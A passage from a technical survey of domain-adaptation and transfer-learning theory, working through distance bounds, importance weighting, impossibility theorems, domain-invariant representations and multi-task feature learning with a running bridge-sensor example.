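Total variation and KL divergence both rise with the number of gauges, d, because every extra reading gives more evidence of which task an input came from. KL divergence rises in proportion to d, and Devroye and colleagues prove that total variation lies between 1/100 and 3/2 times the smaller of 1 and |s² − 1|√d. With enough gauges, even a tiny change of scale makes the two tasks almost perfectly distinguishable. If the readings grow by 1%, the total variation is about 0.005 for one gauge, 0.52 for 10,000 gauges and 0.97 for 100,000, while the excess risk of a linear rule grows by 2% in all three cases.

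The squared loss has no maximum, so neither distance bounds it here. For losses between 0 and 1, a learner could use whichever direction of the KL divergence gives the smaller bound on total variation. That bound adds √(1.8/2) = 0.95 to the source risk for one gauge and 3.0 for ten.

The Wasserstein-2 distance is the smallest root mean square distance that probability must move to turn the source into the target. For one gauge, multiplying each reading by 10 achieves this minimum. It moves a reading x by 9x, so the distance is 9. If a rule's coefficient is off by u, the square root of its excess risk is |u| on the source and 10|u| on the target. The difference, 9|u|, is exactly the distance times the rule's own error. But if a proof takes a supremum over the class, replacing |u| by its largest value, 2, the bound on the target excess risk is vacuous, because it is at least 18² = 324 however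 much data the learner has.

### Why the density ratio does not help

The density ratio multiplies the source error, which is the right form for this problem, but the ratio has no upper bound. For one gauge, it is 0.1 at a reading of 0, 8.6 at a reading of 3 and about 24,000 at a reading of 5.

*Importance weighting* multiplies the loss on each source example by this density ratio at that input, so that the weighted average is an unbiased estimate of the target risk. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, consider the same pair of Gaussians, with standard deviations of 1 and 10, as a seemingly easy case. A source sample contains very few points far from the mean, but these points receive enormous weights. In a sample of m readings, the most extreme one has a weight of order m^0.99, so a handful of examples can determine which rule the learner picks.

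Cortes and colleagues prove guarantees for unbounded weights as long as their second moment, the average of their squares over the source, is finite. For one gauge this average is 1/(s√(2 − s²)) when s² is below 2 and infinite otherwise, so the source's standard deviation must be more than about 0.71 times the target's. They tested ratios on either side of this limit with mixtures of Gaussians in two dimensions. The learner improved quickly with more data at a ratio of 0.75, but at 0.3 its error was still close to 50% after 5,000 examples. The centres of the source and target mixtures also differed, so scale was not the only difficulty.

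Using a Rényi divergence of lower order does not make the bound useful. At s = 10 the divergence is finite only for orders α below 100/99, so the exponent (α − 1)/α in the bound is below 0.01. A source error of 0.001 raised to the power 0.01 is about 0.93, so the bound is vacuous for binary classification.

Kalavasis, Zadik and Zampetakis (2024), in *Transfer Learning Beyond Bounded Density Ratios*, get much further with the inverse ratio, p/q. Their theorem covers polynomials of degree k and any target whose density has a concave logarithm, as a Gaussian does. The expected squared difference between two such polynomials on the target is at most

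C_k × (sup p/q)^(2k) × the same difference on the source,

where C_k depends only on the degree. For one gauge, p/q is largest at a reading of 0, where it equals s. A linear rule has degree 1, so the theorem gives a constant times s², which is the right growth. Applied directly to ten gauges it would give a constant times 10²⁰, because p/q is then s¹⁰ at its largest. However, the error of a linear rule depends on the readings only through the single number u·x, and applying the theorem to that number brings back the factor s².

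The proof uses the fact that a polynomial of low degree cannot be close to zero over much of the target's range and very large elsewhere. The increase in error still depends on the degree. If a learned polynomial differs from the truth by a multiple of x³, its squared error grows by a factor of s⁶, which is a million at s = 10.

### Classifiers instead of regression

Suppose the engineer only wants to predict whether the deck will move up or down, and uses linear classifiers through the origin, which answer "up" when w·x is positive. Multiplying every reading by 10 never changes the sign of w·x, so any two classifiers disagree equally often on calm days and in storms, and the HΔH-divergence is zero. Hanneke and Kpotufe give a more extreme example, in which there is no noise and the inputs are spread evenly over two spheres of different radius. The spheres share no points, so density ratios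 and KL divergence are useless, but every classifier through the origin has the same error on both.

On the bridge, the noise is as large as the signal on calm days, so even the best classifier is wrong 25% of the time. In storms the signal is ten times as large, and the same classifier is wrong only 3.2% of the time. Although the distance is zero, the bound with joint error is vacuous, because it adds the source risk of 0.25 to a λ of 0.28 and gives 0.53. The four-term bound of Mansour and colleagues gives 0.032, the exact target risk, because it includes the noise only once, on the target.

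The result is different for thresholds with a free offset. Suppose there is one gauge, and each classifier outputs yes when the reading is above some threshold t. Two classifiers disagree on the interval between their thresholds, so a pair with thresholds at −2.16 and 2.16 disagrees exactly where the source density exceeds the target density. Half the HΔH-divergence therefore equals the total variation, 0.80. It exceeds ½, the error rate of a coin toss, once the standard deviation of the target readings is a little more than three times that of the source readings.

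With 0-1 loss, this distance can never exceed 1. At s = 100 it is 0.97, while the discrepancy for squared loss is 39,996. The unlimited growth that Peng and colleagues object to therefore comes from the squared loss. But for binary classification, an added penalty of 0.80 is no more informative than 396 was for regression.

The actual cost of the change in scale depends on where the true threshold lies:

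- If it is at 0, a learned threshold of 0.05 is wrong on 2% of calm-weather readings and 0.2% of storm readings, so transfer reduces the error tenfold.
- If it is at 3, a small error in the threshold costs about 8.6 times as much in the storm as on a calm day.
- If it is at 5, there is only about a 0.3% chance that any of 10,000 calm-weather readings lies above it. A classifier that always answers no is wrong on about three calm-weather readings in ten million, but on 31% of storm readings.

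In the last case the loss is real, because a threshold of 5 and one that no reading ever reaches fit the calm-weather data equally well. The distance is 0.80 in all three cases.

### Inputs that shift instead of stretching

A source N(0, 1) and a target N(a, 1) have the same spread but different means. This could happen if a steady wind pushed one gauge's readings upwards without changing how the steel behaves. For linear rules without a constant term, with coefficients between −1 and 1, the distances are:

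| Shift a | Total variation | KL divergence | Second moment of the density ratio | Discrepancy | True factor on excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 4.5 | 8,103 | 36 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.9999994 | 50 | 2.7 × 10⁴³ | 400 | 101 |

The total variation is the probability that a standard Gaussian lies between −a/2 and a/2, by an exact formula that Devroye and colleagues quote for Gaussians with equal covariance. The KL divergence is a²/2 in both directions.

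A coefficient error of u gives an excess risk of u² on the source and (1 + a²)u² on the target, because the mean square of the inputs has risen from 1 to 1 + a². The discrepancy is 4a². As with the change of scale, the added penalty grows at about the same rate as the true factor of 1 + a², but it does not vanish with more data.

The density ratio greatly overstates the true factor here. Cortes and colleagues point out that the ratio is unbounded for any shift, even when the standard deviations are equal. Its second moment is finite, but equals e^(a²). Kalavasis and colleagues prove that, for polynomials of fixed degree, the error a shift causes grows only as a power of the shift's size. For the linear rules above, it grows as a².

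No such guarantee holds for neural networks in general, because a large enough network can match the true rule closely where the source has data and be wrong by any amount elsewhere. Kalavasis and colleagues illustrate the difference by fitting a smooth wave pattern on a small rectangle with a polynomial of degree 20 and with a six-layer network. The polynomial still followed the pattern over a substantial area outside the rectangle, while the network failed completely there.

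## Proofs that a small distance is not enough (2010 to 2019)

Transfer can also fail when the distance is zero. Suppose the weather on the bridge stays calm, but a technician connects every gauge the wrong way round, so each reading changes sign. A Gaussian with mean zero is symmetric, so the new readings have the same distribution as the old ones. Every distance between the two input distributions is zero, and the density ratio is 1 everywhere. But the right coefficients are now −β, and the old rule has a risk of 5, compared with 2 for always predicting zero.

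*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proved that a small distance is not enough for successful transfer, even under covariate shift, where the rule from input to label stays the same.

### Three assumptions, taken in pairs

"Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation" (Ben-David et al., 2010) considers three common assumptions in domain adaptation without target labels: covariate shift, a small HΔH-divergence and a small joint error λ. For each pair of assumptions, it examines whether some learner, given enough data, is guaranteed to get close to the lowest target error in the hypothesis class.

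| Assumptions | Enough for a guarantee? |
|---|---|
| Covariate shift and small divergence | No |
| Covariate shift and small λ | No |
| Small divergence and small λ | Yes, by the distance bound |

Covariate shift cannot replace either of the other two assumptions, and when both of them hold it is redundant.

The proof for the first row uses inputs between 0 and 1 and predictors that answer yes below a threshold and no above it. With 100 possible inputs for each task, it goes as follows.

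1. Place 200 points in a row, alternating between target and source, and make all the points of a task equally likely. Two predictors disagree on the points between their thresholds, and any such stretch contains at most one more point of one task than of the other. Half the divergence is therefore 0.01, and adding points makes it as small as we like.
2. Label every source point no.
3. Consider two possible rules for the target points, one that labels them all yes and one that labels them all no. Because the tasks have no points in common, covariate shift holds either way.
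4. The learner receives labelled source points and unlabelled target points, which look the same under both rules.
5. Whatever predictor the learner returns, its answer at each target point is wrong under exactly one of the two rules. Its two possible target errors therefore add up to 1, and at least one of them is ½ or more.

So for every learner and every sample size, the target error is at least ½ with probability at least ½ under one of the two rules, even though the class contains a perfect target predictor for each rule.

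The two cases differ only in λ, which is 0 if the target points are all labelled "no" and 0.99 if they are all labelled "yes". In the second case, the predictor "always no" has a source error of 0 and a target error of 1. The distance bound is 0 + 0.01 + 0.99 = 1, which equals the target error.

For the second row, the source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and are labelled no between 0.85 and 0.95 and yes elsewhere. The target inputs all lie above 0.95, alternating with source inputs as before, and again are either all yes or all no. Now λ is small in both cases, at 0.10 and 0.05, but half the divergence is 0.95. The best threshold for the source is 0.85, which labels every target input no. A learner that reweights the source data to resemble the target uses only source inputs above 0.95, so it labels them all yes. One of these learners is right about every target input and the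 other is always wrong, but we cannot tell which from the data. Here the large distance reflects a real obstacle, unlike the distance of 396 between calm days and storms.

No input is possible under both tasks in these examples, but Ben-David and colleagues point out that the difficulty can remain even if each target point has a tiny probability under the source. A learner with unlimited source data would eventually see labels at those points, but for any fixed amount of data the probability can be too small to help. They also consider the situation realistic, because when there are far more possible inputs than examples, the same input rarely appears in both samples, so almost any labels the learner sees are compatible with covariate shift.

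### How much data it takes when the tasks overlap

In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner (2012) showed that adaptation can require enormous samples even under assumptions that make the problem much easier. They assumed covariate shift and a density ratio of at most 2, so that every target input is at least half as likely under the source. Their class contains only two predictors, "always yes" and "always no", one of which is perfect on the target. The divergence is zero, and a single labelled target example would be enough to identify the correct predictor.

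Without that label, suppose there are N possible inputs and the learner wants a target error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Redko and colleagues give the result: no learner can manage this for all such tasks unless

labelled source examples + unlabelled target examples ≥ √( (1 − 2(ε + δ)) N ).

If each input consists of 30 yes-or-no answers and ε and δ are both 0.1, this is about 25,000 examples. With 60 answers it is about 830 million.

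A simple case explains the square root. Suppose the source is uniform over all N inputs, with a random half labelled yes, and the target is uniform over either the yes half or the no half. The learner can tell which half it is only if some input appears in both samples. Any given pair of a source and a target example matches with probability 1/N, so the number of pairs has to be comparable to N, which requires at least on the order of √N examples in total. The number of pairs also explains why a group of 23 people is more likely than not to include two with the same birthday.

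*Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, 2012) points out that if the class contained a perfect predictor for the source, a bounded density ratio would be enough for the learner to succeed without target data. The example does not meet this condition, because its class fits the target perfectly but is wrong on half the source.

Smooth labelling rules reduce the problem but do not remove it. Suppose the inputs are readings from ten gauges, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, and inputs with different labels are always at least 1/9 apart. A second theorem by Ben-David and Urner still requires about 77,000 examples for the same ε and δ.

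However, most of these examples can be unlabelled. Their algorithm divides the space of inputs into small boxes, discards the source examples in boxes that contain no target input, and fits a predictor to the rest. The number of labelled examples it needs depends on the VC dimension, as in ordinary learning. But the unlabelled target inputs must fall in nearly every box that matters. For N possible inputs, the guarantee requires on the order of N ln N of them, far more than the lower bound of √N.

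### Training a network to hide the task

In the 2010s, many researchers used the distance bound as a recipe for training neural networks. A network first turns each input into a *representation*, a list of numbers, and then predicts the label from it. If source and target inputs have the same distribution of representations, the representation is *domain-invariant*, and the divergence computed on it is zero. As *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) describes, a common approach is to minimise

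source risk + α × distance between the two distributions of representations,

where α sets the weight of the distance. In the domain-adversarial network that Ganin and colleagues introduced in 2016, one part of the network tries to tell source from target, and the representation is trained to make it fail.

Zhao and colleagues constructed an example in which this objective reaches its minimum but the target error is 1. Source inputs are uniform between −1 and 0, and the label is yes above −½. Target inputs are uniform between 1 and 2, and the label is yes below 1½. The predictor "yes between −½ and 1½" makes no errors on either task, so λ is 0 for a class of intervals.

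Now let the representation add 1 to every source input and subtract 1 from every target input. The inputs of both tasks become uniform between 0 and 1, so every distance between their distributions is zero. But the inputs labelled yes are above ½ on the source and below ½ on the target. Any answer for a given input is right on one task and wrong on the other, so the two errors always add up to 1, and a predictor with no source error is wrong on every target input.

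Leaving the inputs unchanged would have been safer. An interval that fits the source perfectly must start at −½ but can end anywhere above 0, and its target error is at most ½ wherever it ends.

Replacing each target input x with 2 − x instead of x − 1 would have worked perfectly. The target would again be uniform between 0 and 1, but its yes labels would be above ½, as on the source. The two representations have the same source error and the same distance, so the training objective has the same value for both, although the target error is 0 with 2 − x and 1 with x − 1.

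### When the labels have different frequencies

Zhao and colleagues also proved a lower bound that applies to every method of this kind. It uses the *Jensen–Shannon distance*, which ranges from 0 to 1. To compute it, one takes the KL divergence of each distribution from an equal mixture of the two, averages the results and takes the square root. If the label distributions are further apart than the representations, then

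source error + target error ≥ ½ (distance between labels − distance between representations)².

In the proof, the predictor's only input is the representation, so its predictions on the two tasks are no further apart than the representations. On each task, the distance between the predictions and the true labels is at most the square root of the error. By the triangle inequality, the distance between the true label distributions is at most the distance between the representations plus the two square roots, and rearranging gives the bound.

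Suppose half the source labels and 90% of the target labels are yes. The Jensen–Shannon distance between the two label distributions is 0.38, so with a domain-invariant representation the source and target errors must add up to at least 0.07. A direct argument gives a stronger bound, because the predictor must answer yes equally often on both tasks. If it is perfect on the source, it answers yes half the time, so it is wrong on at least 40% of the target, whereas always answering yes would be wrong on only 10%.

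*Towards Conditional Feature Alignment for Cross-Domain Counting* (2025) applies this to counting objects in images. If the target images are more crowded than the source images, a representation that hides which task an image came from must also hide some information about how crowded the image is. The paper therefore argues for preserving the difference in crowding.

To test the theory, Zhao and colleagues trained domain-adversarial networks to transfer between three collections of digit images whose digit frequencies differ. In all four transfers they plotted, target accuracy rose quickly in the first ten or so iterations and then slowly fell, while source accuracy kept rising. This fits the lower bound but does not show that the difference in label frequencies caused the fall. A representation that matched the wrong digits to each other, as in the one-dimensional example, could have the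 same effect. The lower bound does not reflect that kind of failure. In that example, half the labels are yes on both tasks, so the bound is 0 even though the source and target errors add up to 1.

### Was the distance bound at fault?

These results are consistent with the distance bound, which always included λ. In the one-dimensional example, the representation lowers the half-divergence term from 1 to 0 and raises λ from 0 to 1, so for a predictor with no source error the bound is 1 both before and after. Zhao and colleagues give the same explanation. Redko and colleagues quote the original theorists' warning that when λ is large, training on the source alone cannot be expected to produce a good target predictor.

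This defends the theorem but not the methods, which minimise only two of its three terms. Even if λ is small for the original inputs, it can grow as the representation changes during training, and nobody can monitor it without target labels. The theorists also made λ easy to overlook in how they described the approach. In his 2012 slides, Ben-David calls for a representation in which the two tasks look similar and the source is still easy to classify, and he does not mention λ until he gives the bound a few slides later.

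Zhao and colleagues proposed a bound that replaces λ with the average difference between the two labelling rules, but it still needs an assumption about the labels. They concluded that under covariate shift, where this difference is zero, similar input distributions and a small source error are enough for a small target error. The alternating points are a counterexample. One rule labels both tasks, the distance is 0.01 and "always no" has a source error of 0, yet its target error can be 1. The paper states the bound for any class, but the lemma behind it covers only differences between predictors in the class, so the labelling rules must belong to the class too. If the class included the alternating rule, that rule and "always no" would disagree on every target point and on no source point, so the distance would be 1.

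*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) explicitly assumes that, among inputs with the same label, the representation has the same distribution on both tasks. The learner can then correct for different label frequencies by reweighting. If 50% of source examples and 90% of target examples are labelled yes, each yes example gets nine times the weight of a no example. The assumption excludes the one-dimensional example, where the yes inputs end up in different halves of the interval.

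### What a distance between inputs guarantees

If the HΔH-divergence is small, predictors in the class that nearly agree on the source also nearly agree on the target, but they may all be wrong on the target. A large divergence may come from a pair of predictors that the source data has already ruled out, as in the threshold example.

Transfer may be possible even when the source data cannot rule the pair out. The 2010 theorems concern the worst labelling rule for each learner. *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Dong, Liu and Mao, 2025) instead averages the target error over a known distribution of possible tasks. If the target points in the alternating example were all yes in one case out of a hundred and all no in the rest, a learner that always answered no would have an average error of 0.01. But the probability of each case is rarely known.

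In one of their examples, the source inputs lie on a vertical line segment and the target inputs on a parallel one. A straight line through the centres of both segments separates the yes labels from the no labels. Its slope varies from case to case, and the target segment moves up or down with it. The segments share no points, and half the divergence is 1, its largest possible value. Yet one source label is enough to identify the yes side of the line, and the average of the unlabelled target inputs shows where the line crosses the target segment. The learner succeeds because the position of the target inputs depends on the labelling rule in a known way, and a distance between the inputs does not include that information.

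## Assuming that tasks share a transformation or a representation (2000 to 2021)

Distance bounds compare the inputs of two tasks and account for the relation between their labelling rules only through λ. Researchers in multi-task learning instead assume that the labelling rules of different tasks have something in common, and study how much less data each task needs once a learner has found the common part. Their main theorems contain no distance between the tasks' data, but they assume that the learner has labels from every task, including a few from the target.

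### An environment of tasks

A hypothesis class has to be large enough to contain a good predictor, but small enough for a learner to find that predictor from a reasonable number of examples. An expert usually chooses the class, but Baxter (2000), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, studied a learner that chooses it from experience with other tasks.

Baxter assumes an *environment*, a probability distribution over tasks. The learner receives n tasks drawn from it, with m labelled examples of each, and a family of candidate classes of predictors. For each class, it finds the lowest training error that any predictor in the class reaches on each task, and averages these errors over the tasks. It then picks the class with the lowest average. Baxter proves that if n and m are both large enough, this class will also contain good predictors for new tasks from the same environment, on average.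 Some new tasks can still turn out badly, but the average limits how many. If the lowest risk in the class averages 2% over new tasks, it can be 10% or more on at most one in five.

The clearest gain is for neural networks whose first layers compute k features with W adjustable weights, shared by all tasks, while a last layer combines the features separately for each task. For a fixed accuracy, the number of examples needed per task is of order

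k + W/n.

Ignoring constants, with 20 features and 10,000 shared weights this comes to 10,020 examples for a single task, 120 each for 100 tasks and 30 each for 1,000 tasks. A new task then needs about 20 examples, because the features are already known. For networks with yes-or-no units, Baxter proved a lower bound of the same form, so no learner can do much better in the worst case.

The constants are too large for the bound to give useful numerical guarantees. For a single task and linear classifiers with ten inputs, Baxter's formula requires about 1.1 million examples to guarantee, with 95% probability, that the true error is within 0.1 of the training error. The theorem also requires a number of tasks of order W to guarantee that the features suit new tasks, which seems far too pessimistic. In an experiment by Baxter and Bartlett, features with several hundred thousand weights, learned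 from only 400 Japanese characters, were good enough to classify about 2,600 others.

Baxter's theorem allows the tasks to have very different inputs, but new tasks must come from the same environment as the old ones. An engineer who learned features from small road bridges has no guarantee that they will work for a suspension bridge. Testing them on a few held-out road bridges would show only whether they work on new road bridges.

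### Tasks that are transformed copies of each other

*Exploiting Task Relatedness for Multiple Task Learning* (Ben-David and Schuller, 2003) and *A Notion of Task Relatedness Yielding Provable Multiple-Task Learning Guarantees* (Ben-David and Borbely, 2008) use a more specific assumption, under which two tasks are related if a transformation from a known family turns the data of one into the data of the other without changing the label of any input. The technician's change of units on the bridge is an example, but the storm is not, because the deck also moves more.

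The theory requires the family to be a *group*, meaning that every transformation can be undone by one in the family, and applying two in a row is equivalent to applying one in the family. Transforming the inputs of any predictor in the hypothesis class must also give a predictor in the class. The class then splits into *equivalence classes*, sets of predictors that differ only by a transformation of their inputs. For example, if the transformations multiply all readings by any positive number, the equivalence class of a linear rule w contains all its positive multiples.

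The learner works in two stages.

1. For each equivalence class, it finds the member with the lowest training error on each task, and averages these errors over all tasks. It keeps the equivalence class with the lowest average.
2. From that equivalence class, it picks the member with the lowest error on the target examples.

The first stage uses Baxter's method, with equivalence classes as the candidates. Baxter's guarantee covers only the average error over the training tasks, but the guarantee here covers each task, as *Learning Multiple Tasks with Kernel Methods* points out. If a predictor is wrong 5% of the time on one task, its transformed version is wrong 5% of the time on the transformed task. The lowest risk in an equivalence class is therefore the same on every task, so if the average is low, the risk is low on each task.

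The number of target examples now depends on the VC dimension of the largest equivalence class instead of that of the whole hypothesis class. Suppose the engineer wants to predict whether the deck will rise by more than a centimetre, using classifiers that answer yes when w·x is above a threshold t. With ten gauges, this class has VC dimension 11. Multiplying the readings by an unknown factor changes only the threshold for a given w, so each equivalence class has VC dimension 1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the learner needs about an eleventh as many target examples.

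For the squared loss, the least-squares formula shows the same kind of saving. After the change of units, an engineer with 10,000 calm-weather records already knows the direction of β almost exactly and needs to estimate only one factor. Bringing the excess risk below 0.1 then takes about 13 labelled records in the new units, compared with 111 if all ten coefficients are estimated from scratch. The calculation does not use the discrepancy between the two tasks, which is 396.

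The smaller the family of transformations, the fewer target labels are needed. If the only possible fault is that a technician connected all the gauges backwards, the candidates are β and −β, and a few labels are enough to choose between them. If a wiring fault has instead mixed the ten signals by an unknown rotation, the equivalence class of β contains every vector of the same length. The old records then determine only that length, and the target data must fix the vector's direction, which accounts for nine of its ten degrees of freedom. Unlabelled readings do not help, because rotating independent Gaussian readings of equal variance leaves their distribution unchanged.

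The first stage is easy for linear rules, whose equivalence classes are directions. It is hard for most other predictors, because the learner has to search over equivalence classes and fit every task separately within each one. Peng and colleagues argue that this difficulty undermines the statistical benefit.

The learner also has to know the family of transformations in advance. Montasser, Shao and Abbe (2024), in *Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization*, point out that, under mild conditions, for any two distributions of inputs there is a transformation that turns one into the other. Assuming that the inputs are related by a transformation therefore does not constrain the distributions unless the family is restricted.

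Knowing the family of transformations helps a lot, because the learner can transform its own source examples. Montasser and colleagues look for one predictor that works on every transformed version of the source, and they do not need the family to be a group. With k known transformations, the number of source examples needed grows only with the logarithm of k, whereas learning k arbitrary distributions takes a number proportional to k. If the transformations are linear and the predictors begin with an arbitrary linear map, as many neural networks do, the bound is no larger than for learning the source alone.

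But a single predictor that works for all versions may not exist. In the bridge example, any linear rule used for both the old and the new units has a risk of at least 1.67 in one of them, compared with 1 for the right rule and 2 for always predicting zero. Including too many transformations can also make the learner choose a predictor that does badly under transformations where it could have done well. In an example from the paper, one predictor has an error of 1% under two transformations and 49% under a third, while another has 49% under all three. A learner that minimises the worst error may return either. Montasser and colleagues therefore propose a second method for when the right family of transformations is uncertain, which looks for a predictor with low error under as many transformations as possible.

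### A shared representation with a head for each task

A more common assumption is that every task's predictor first computes the same features from the input, then applies its own simple *head*, usually a linear rule. Baxter's neural networks have this form. Researchers later studied how quickly the error on a new target task falls as the number of source tasks T, the number of examples per source task n, and the number of target examples m increase.

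*The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning* (Maurer and colleagues, 2016) kept the assumption that tasks are drawn at random from an environment. *On the Theory of Transfer Learning* (Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin, 2020) replaced that assumption with a condition on the source tasks, called task diversity. *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2021) obtained a faster rate for k linear features of d inputs.

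| Result | Excess risk on the target, up to constants and logarithms |
|---|---|
| Maurer and colleagues | 1/√T + 1/√m |
| Tripuraneni and colleagues | (1/ν) √((C + Tc) / nT) + √(c/m) |
| Du and colleagues | dk/(nT) + k/m |

Here C and c measure the richness of the possible features and of the possible heads, and ν measures diversity. In each row, the first term is the error from learning the features and the second is the error from fitting a head on the target. In the first row, more examples per source task do not reduce the 1/√T factor, because the T tasks are still a sample of size T from the environment. In the other two rows, all nT source examples count towards learning the features.

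*Task diversity* means that the source tasks together use all the features. When heads are linear, each task's head is a vector a of k coefficients, one for each feature. Then ν is the smallest value, over all unit vectors v, of the average of (a·v)² across the source tasks. It is zero if there is a combination of the features that no source task depends on. Tripuraneni and colleagues give a more general definition that also covers nonlinear heads. Roughly, errors in the learned features can raise the risk on a new task by at most 1/ν times as much as they raise it on the average source task.

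### Fifty bridges

The savings can be large. The figures in this example are new calculations based on the least-squares formula and a first-order approximation of the error in the features.

Suppose an engineer looks after 51 bridges of the same design, each with 100 gauges instead of ten. The readings and the noise again have variance 1. The deck's movement depends on the readings only through three weighted sums, which measure bending, twisting and sway. The weights are the same for all bridges, but the engineer does not know them. Each bridge has its own three head coefficients, which determine how its deck responds to the three sums. The squares of these coefficients add up to 1, so always predicting zero has an excess risk of 1.

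Fifty of the bridges have 200 labelled records each, and the last one is new. The engineer wants an excess risk of 0.1 on the new bridge:

| What the engineer knows | Labelled records needed from the new bridge |
|---|---|
| Nothing from other bridges | 1,101 |
| Features learned from the 50 bridges | about 48 |
| The exact features | 34 |

None of the 50 bridges could have taught the engineer much alone. With 200 records and 100 coefficients, least squares has an expected excess risk of 1.01, slightly worse than always predicting zero. Together they have 10,000 records for three shared directions. If their heads are spread evenly over bending, twisting and sway, then ν is ⅓, and the error in the learned features adds about

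(100 − 3) / (10,000 × ⅓) = 0.029

to the excess risk on the new bridge. Fitting three head coefficients to 48 records adds the remaining 0.07. With only five source bridges, the error in the features would already be about 0.3, and no amount of data from the new bridge could reduce it unless the engineer also revised the features.

### When the source tasks are not diverse

If the 50 old bridges only bend and the new one only twists, the engineer can estimate the bending sum very precisely from the source data but learns nothing about twisting. Using the learned features on the new bridge leaves an excess risk of about 1, no matter how many records come from the old bridges. The engineer has to learn the twisting sum from the new bridge, which takes about 1,100 records.

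If twisting accounts for 1% of the squared head coefficients on the old bridges instead of a third, the engineer can still learn it from those bridges, but needs 33 times as many source records for the same accuracy. Fifty tasks may therefore be much less useful than three well-chosen ones.

*Theoretical bounds on estimation error for meta-learning* (Lucas, Ren and colleagues, 2020) proves a related limit that does not depend on a shared representation. The environment contains a number of clearly different tasks, only some of which appear in training. If the learner has only a few examples of the new task, its worst-case error cannot fall to zero, even with unlimited data from the training tasks. If there are 1,024 possible tasks, 50 of them in training, and the new-task examples carry at most two bits of information, the worst-case loss is at least 69% of the loss from missing the right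 parameters by half the distance between neighbouring tasks. This bound is for the worst case over tasks with little in common, so it does not rule out the saving on the 51 bridges, where the new task uses only features that the old ones have revealed.

Learning shared features also requires enough examples of each task. *Metalearning with Very Few Samples Per Task* (2023) shows that for linear classifiers on k shared linear features, k + 2 examples per task are enough to learn the features, but k + 1 are not. A linear classifier with k features and a free threshold can usually produce any labels on k + 1 points, so almost any choice of features fits that many examples. With one more example, a wrong choice can fail to fit. However, the number of tasks needed grows exponentially with k, and k + 2 examples are still too few to learn an accurate classifier for any one task.

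### What the data can check

The engineer can use the source data to check whether one set of features fits all the source tasks, but not whether that set is complete. If all the old bridges only bend, a single feature fits them perfectly, and tasks that all use that one feature are diverse by the definition of ν. The engineer can detect the missing feature only by testing the new rule on further labelled records from the new bridge. The rule's risk there should be about 1.1, and a value near 2 would mean that the learned features are useless.

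No distance appears in these rates, but they rely on assumptions about the inputs. Tripuraneni and colleagues assume that all tasks have the same distribution of inputs, and Du and colleagues assume that the source inputs vary enough in every direction in which the target inputs vary. If the new bridge stood in a storm, the error from the features would grow a hundredfold, from 0.029 to 2.9. This larger error is about 3% of the variance of the deck's movement, and it would still shrink as the source data grow.

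Wang, Mendez and colleagues (2023), in *Gap Minimization for Knowledge Sharing and Transfer*, criticise existing theory for either ignoring the distance between tasks or comparing only their inputs. They propose comparing tasks by how well a model trained on one performs on another, which accounts for the labels but requires labels from both tasks.

Using a separate head for each task also requires information about which task an input belongs to. Peng and colleagues point out that some forms of continual learning do not provide this information. For example, a model may learn to recognise the digits 0 to 4 first and 5 to 9 later, and then have to identify any digit without a label showing which group it comes from.

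Good features do not solve this problem. Suppose half the readings come from a bridge with correctly connected gauges and half from one with every gauge reversed. Both tasks share the feature β·x, with a head of 1 on the first bridge and −1 on the second. An engineer who knows which bridge each reading comes from has a risk of 1. But the readings don't identify the bridge, so without being told, the engineer's best prediction for any reading is zero, the average of β·x and −β·x, and the risk is 2.

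## Tighter distances, and the values the bounds take on neural networks (2015 to 2025)

A learner without target labels cannot fit a new head, so it still needs a bound that compares inputs. From 2015 on, several groups kept the form of the distance bound but tried to define a smaller distance. The original distance is a supremum over all pairs of predictors, but the proof needs only the pair consisting of the learned predictor h and the predictor g with the smallest joint error. Most of the newer distances take the supremum over fewer pairs.

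### Searching fewer pairs of predictors

After training, the learner knows h, and only g is still unknown. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Theory and Algorithm for Domain Adaptation*, therefore fix h and let only the other predictor vary. Their *disparity discrepancy* is

d_h(P, Q) = sup [ Q(h′ ≠ h) − P(h′ ≠ h) ], over all h′ in the class.

The bound is still the sum of source risk, distance and λ. In the threshold example, where the learned threshold is 0.52, the distance falls from 0.50 to 0.26, but it still doesn't go to zero with more data. Fixing h barely reduces the distance for the bridge. The class still contains −β, so the same definition with squared loss gives a distance of about 396.

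The new distance also has no absolute value, so it counts only disagreements that are more frequent on the target than on the source. If the engineer trains in storms and predicts on calm days, any two linear rules differ less on the target, so the distance is 0 instead of 396, and the bound correctly shows that the error does not grow.

Zhang and colleagues also adapted the distance to networks that give each possible answer a score. They replaced the 0-1 loss with a *margin loss*, which is zero only when the right answer's score exceeds every other score by at least a chosen margin ρ. A larger ρ reduces the sampling terms but raises the source loss. With k possible answers, one sampling term includes a factor of k²/ρ, which is 961/ρ for 31 categories.

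A bigger improvement comes from *localisation*, which also leaves out predictors with a high source error. *On Localized Discrepancy for Domain Adaptation* (2020) develops such distances. In the threshold example, the thresholds that are wrong on at most 1% of the source lie between 0.48 and 0.52. If we compare h only with these, the largest gap is 0.02, and it shrinks to zero as the data rule out more thresholds. On the bridge, comparing only rules with a source excess risk of at most 0.001 reduces the distance from 396 to 0.4.

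The table gives the resulting bounds, newly calculated from the definitions. The bridge column is for 10,000 calm-weather records, and the KL divergence row uses a distance explained below.

| Predictors compared | Thresholds: bound on target risk | Bridge: bound on target excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.51 | 396 |
| The learned predictor with all others | 0.27 | about 396 |
| The same, using KL divergence | 0.56 | does not apply |
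| The learned predictor with others of low source error | 0.03 | 0.4 |
| *True value* | *0.02* | *0.1* |

Localisation still adds a penalty to the source risk, so it cannot show that the target error falls faster than the source error. It also needs a cut-off for "low source error". If the cut-off is too strict, it may exclude the only predictors that do well on both tasks, which raises the joint error term. Without target labels, the learner cannot tell when this happens.

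### Weights that depend on the predictor

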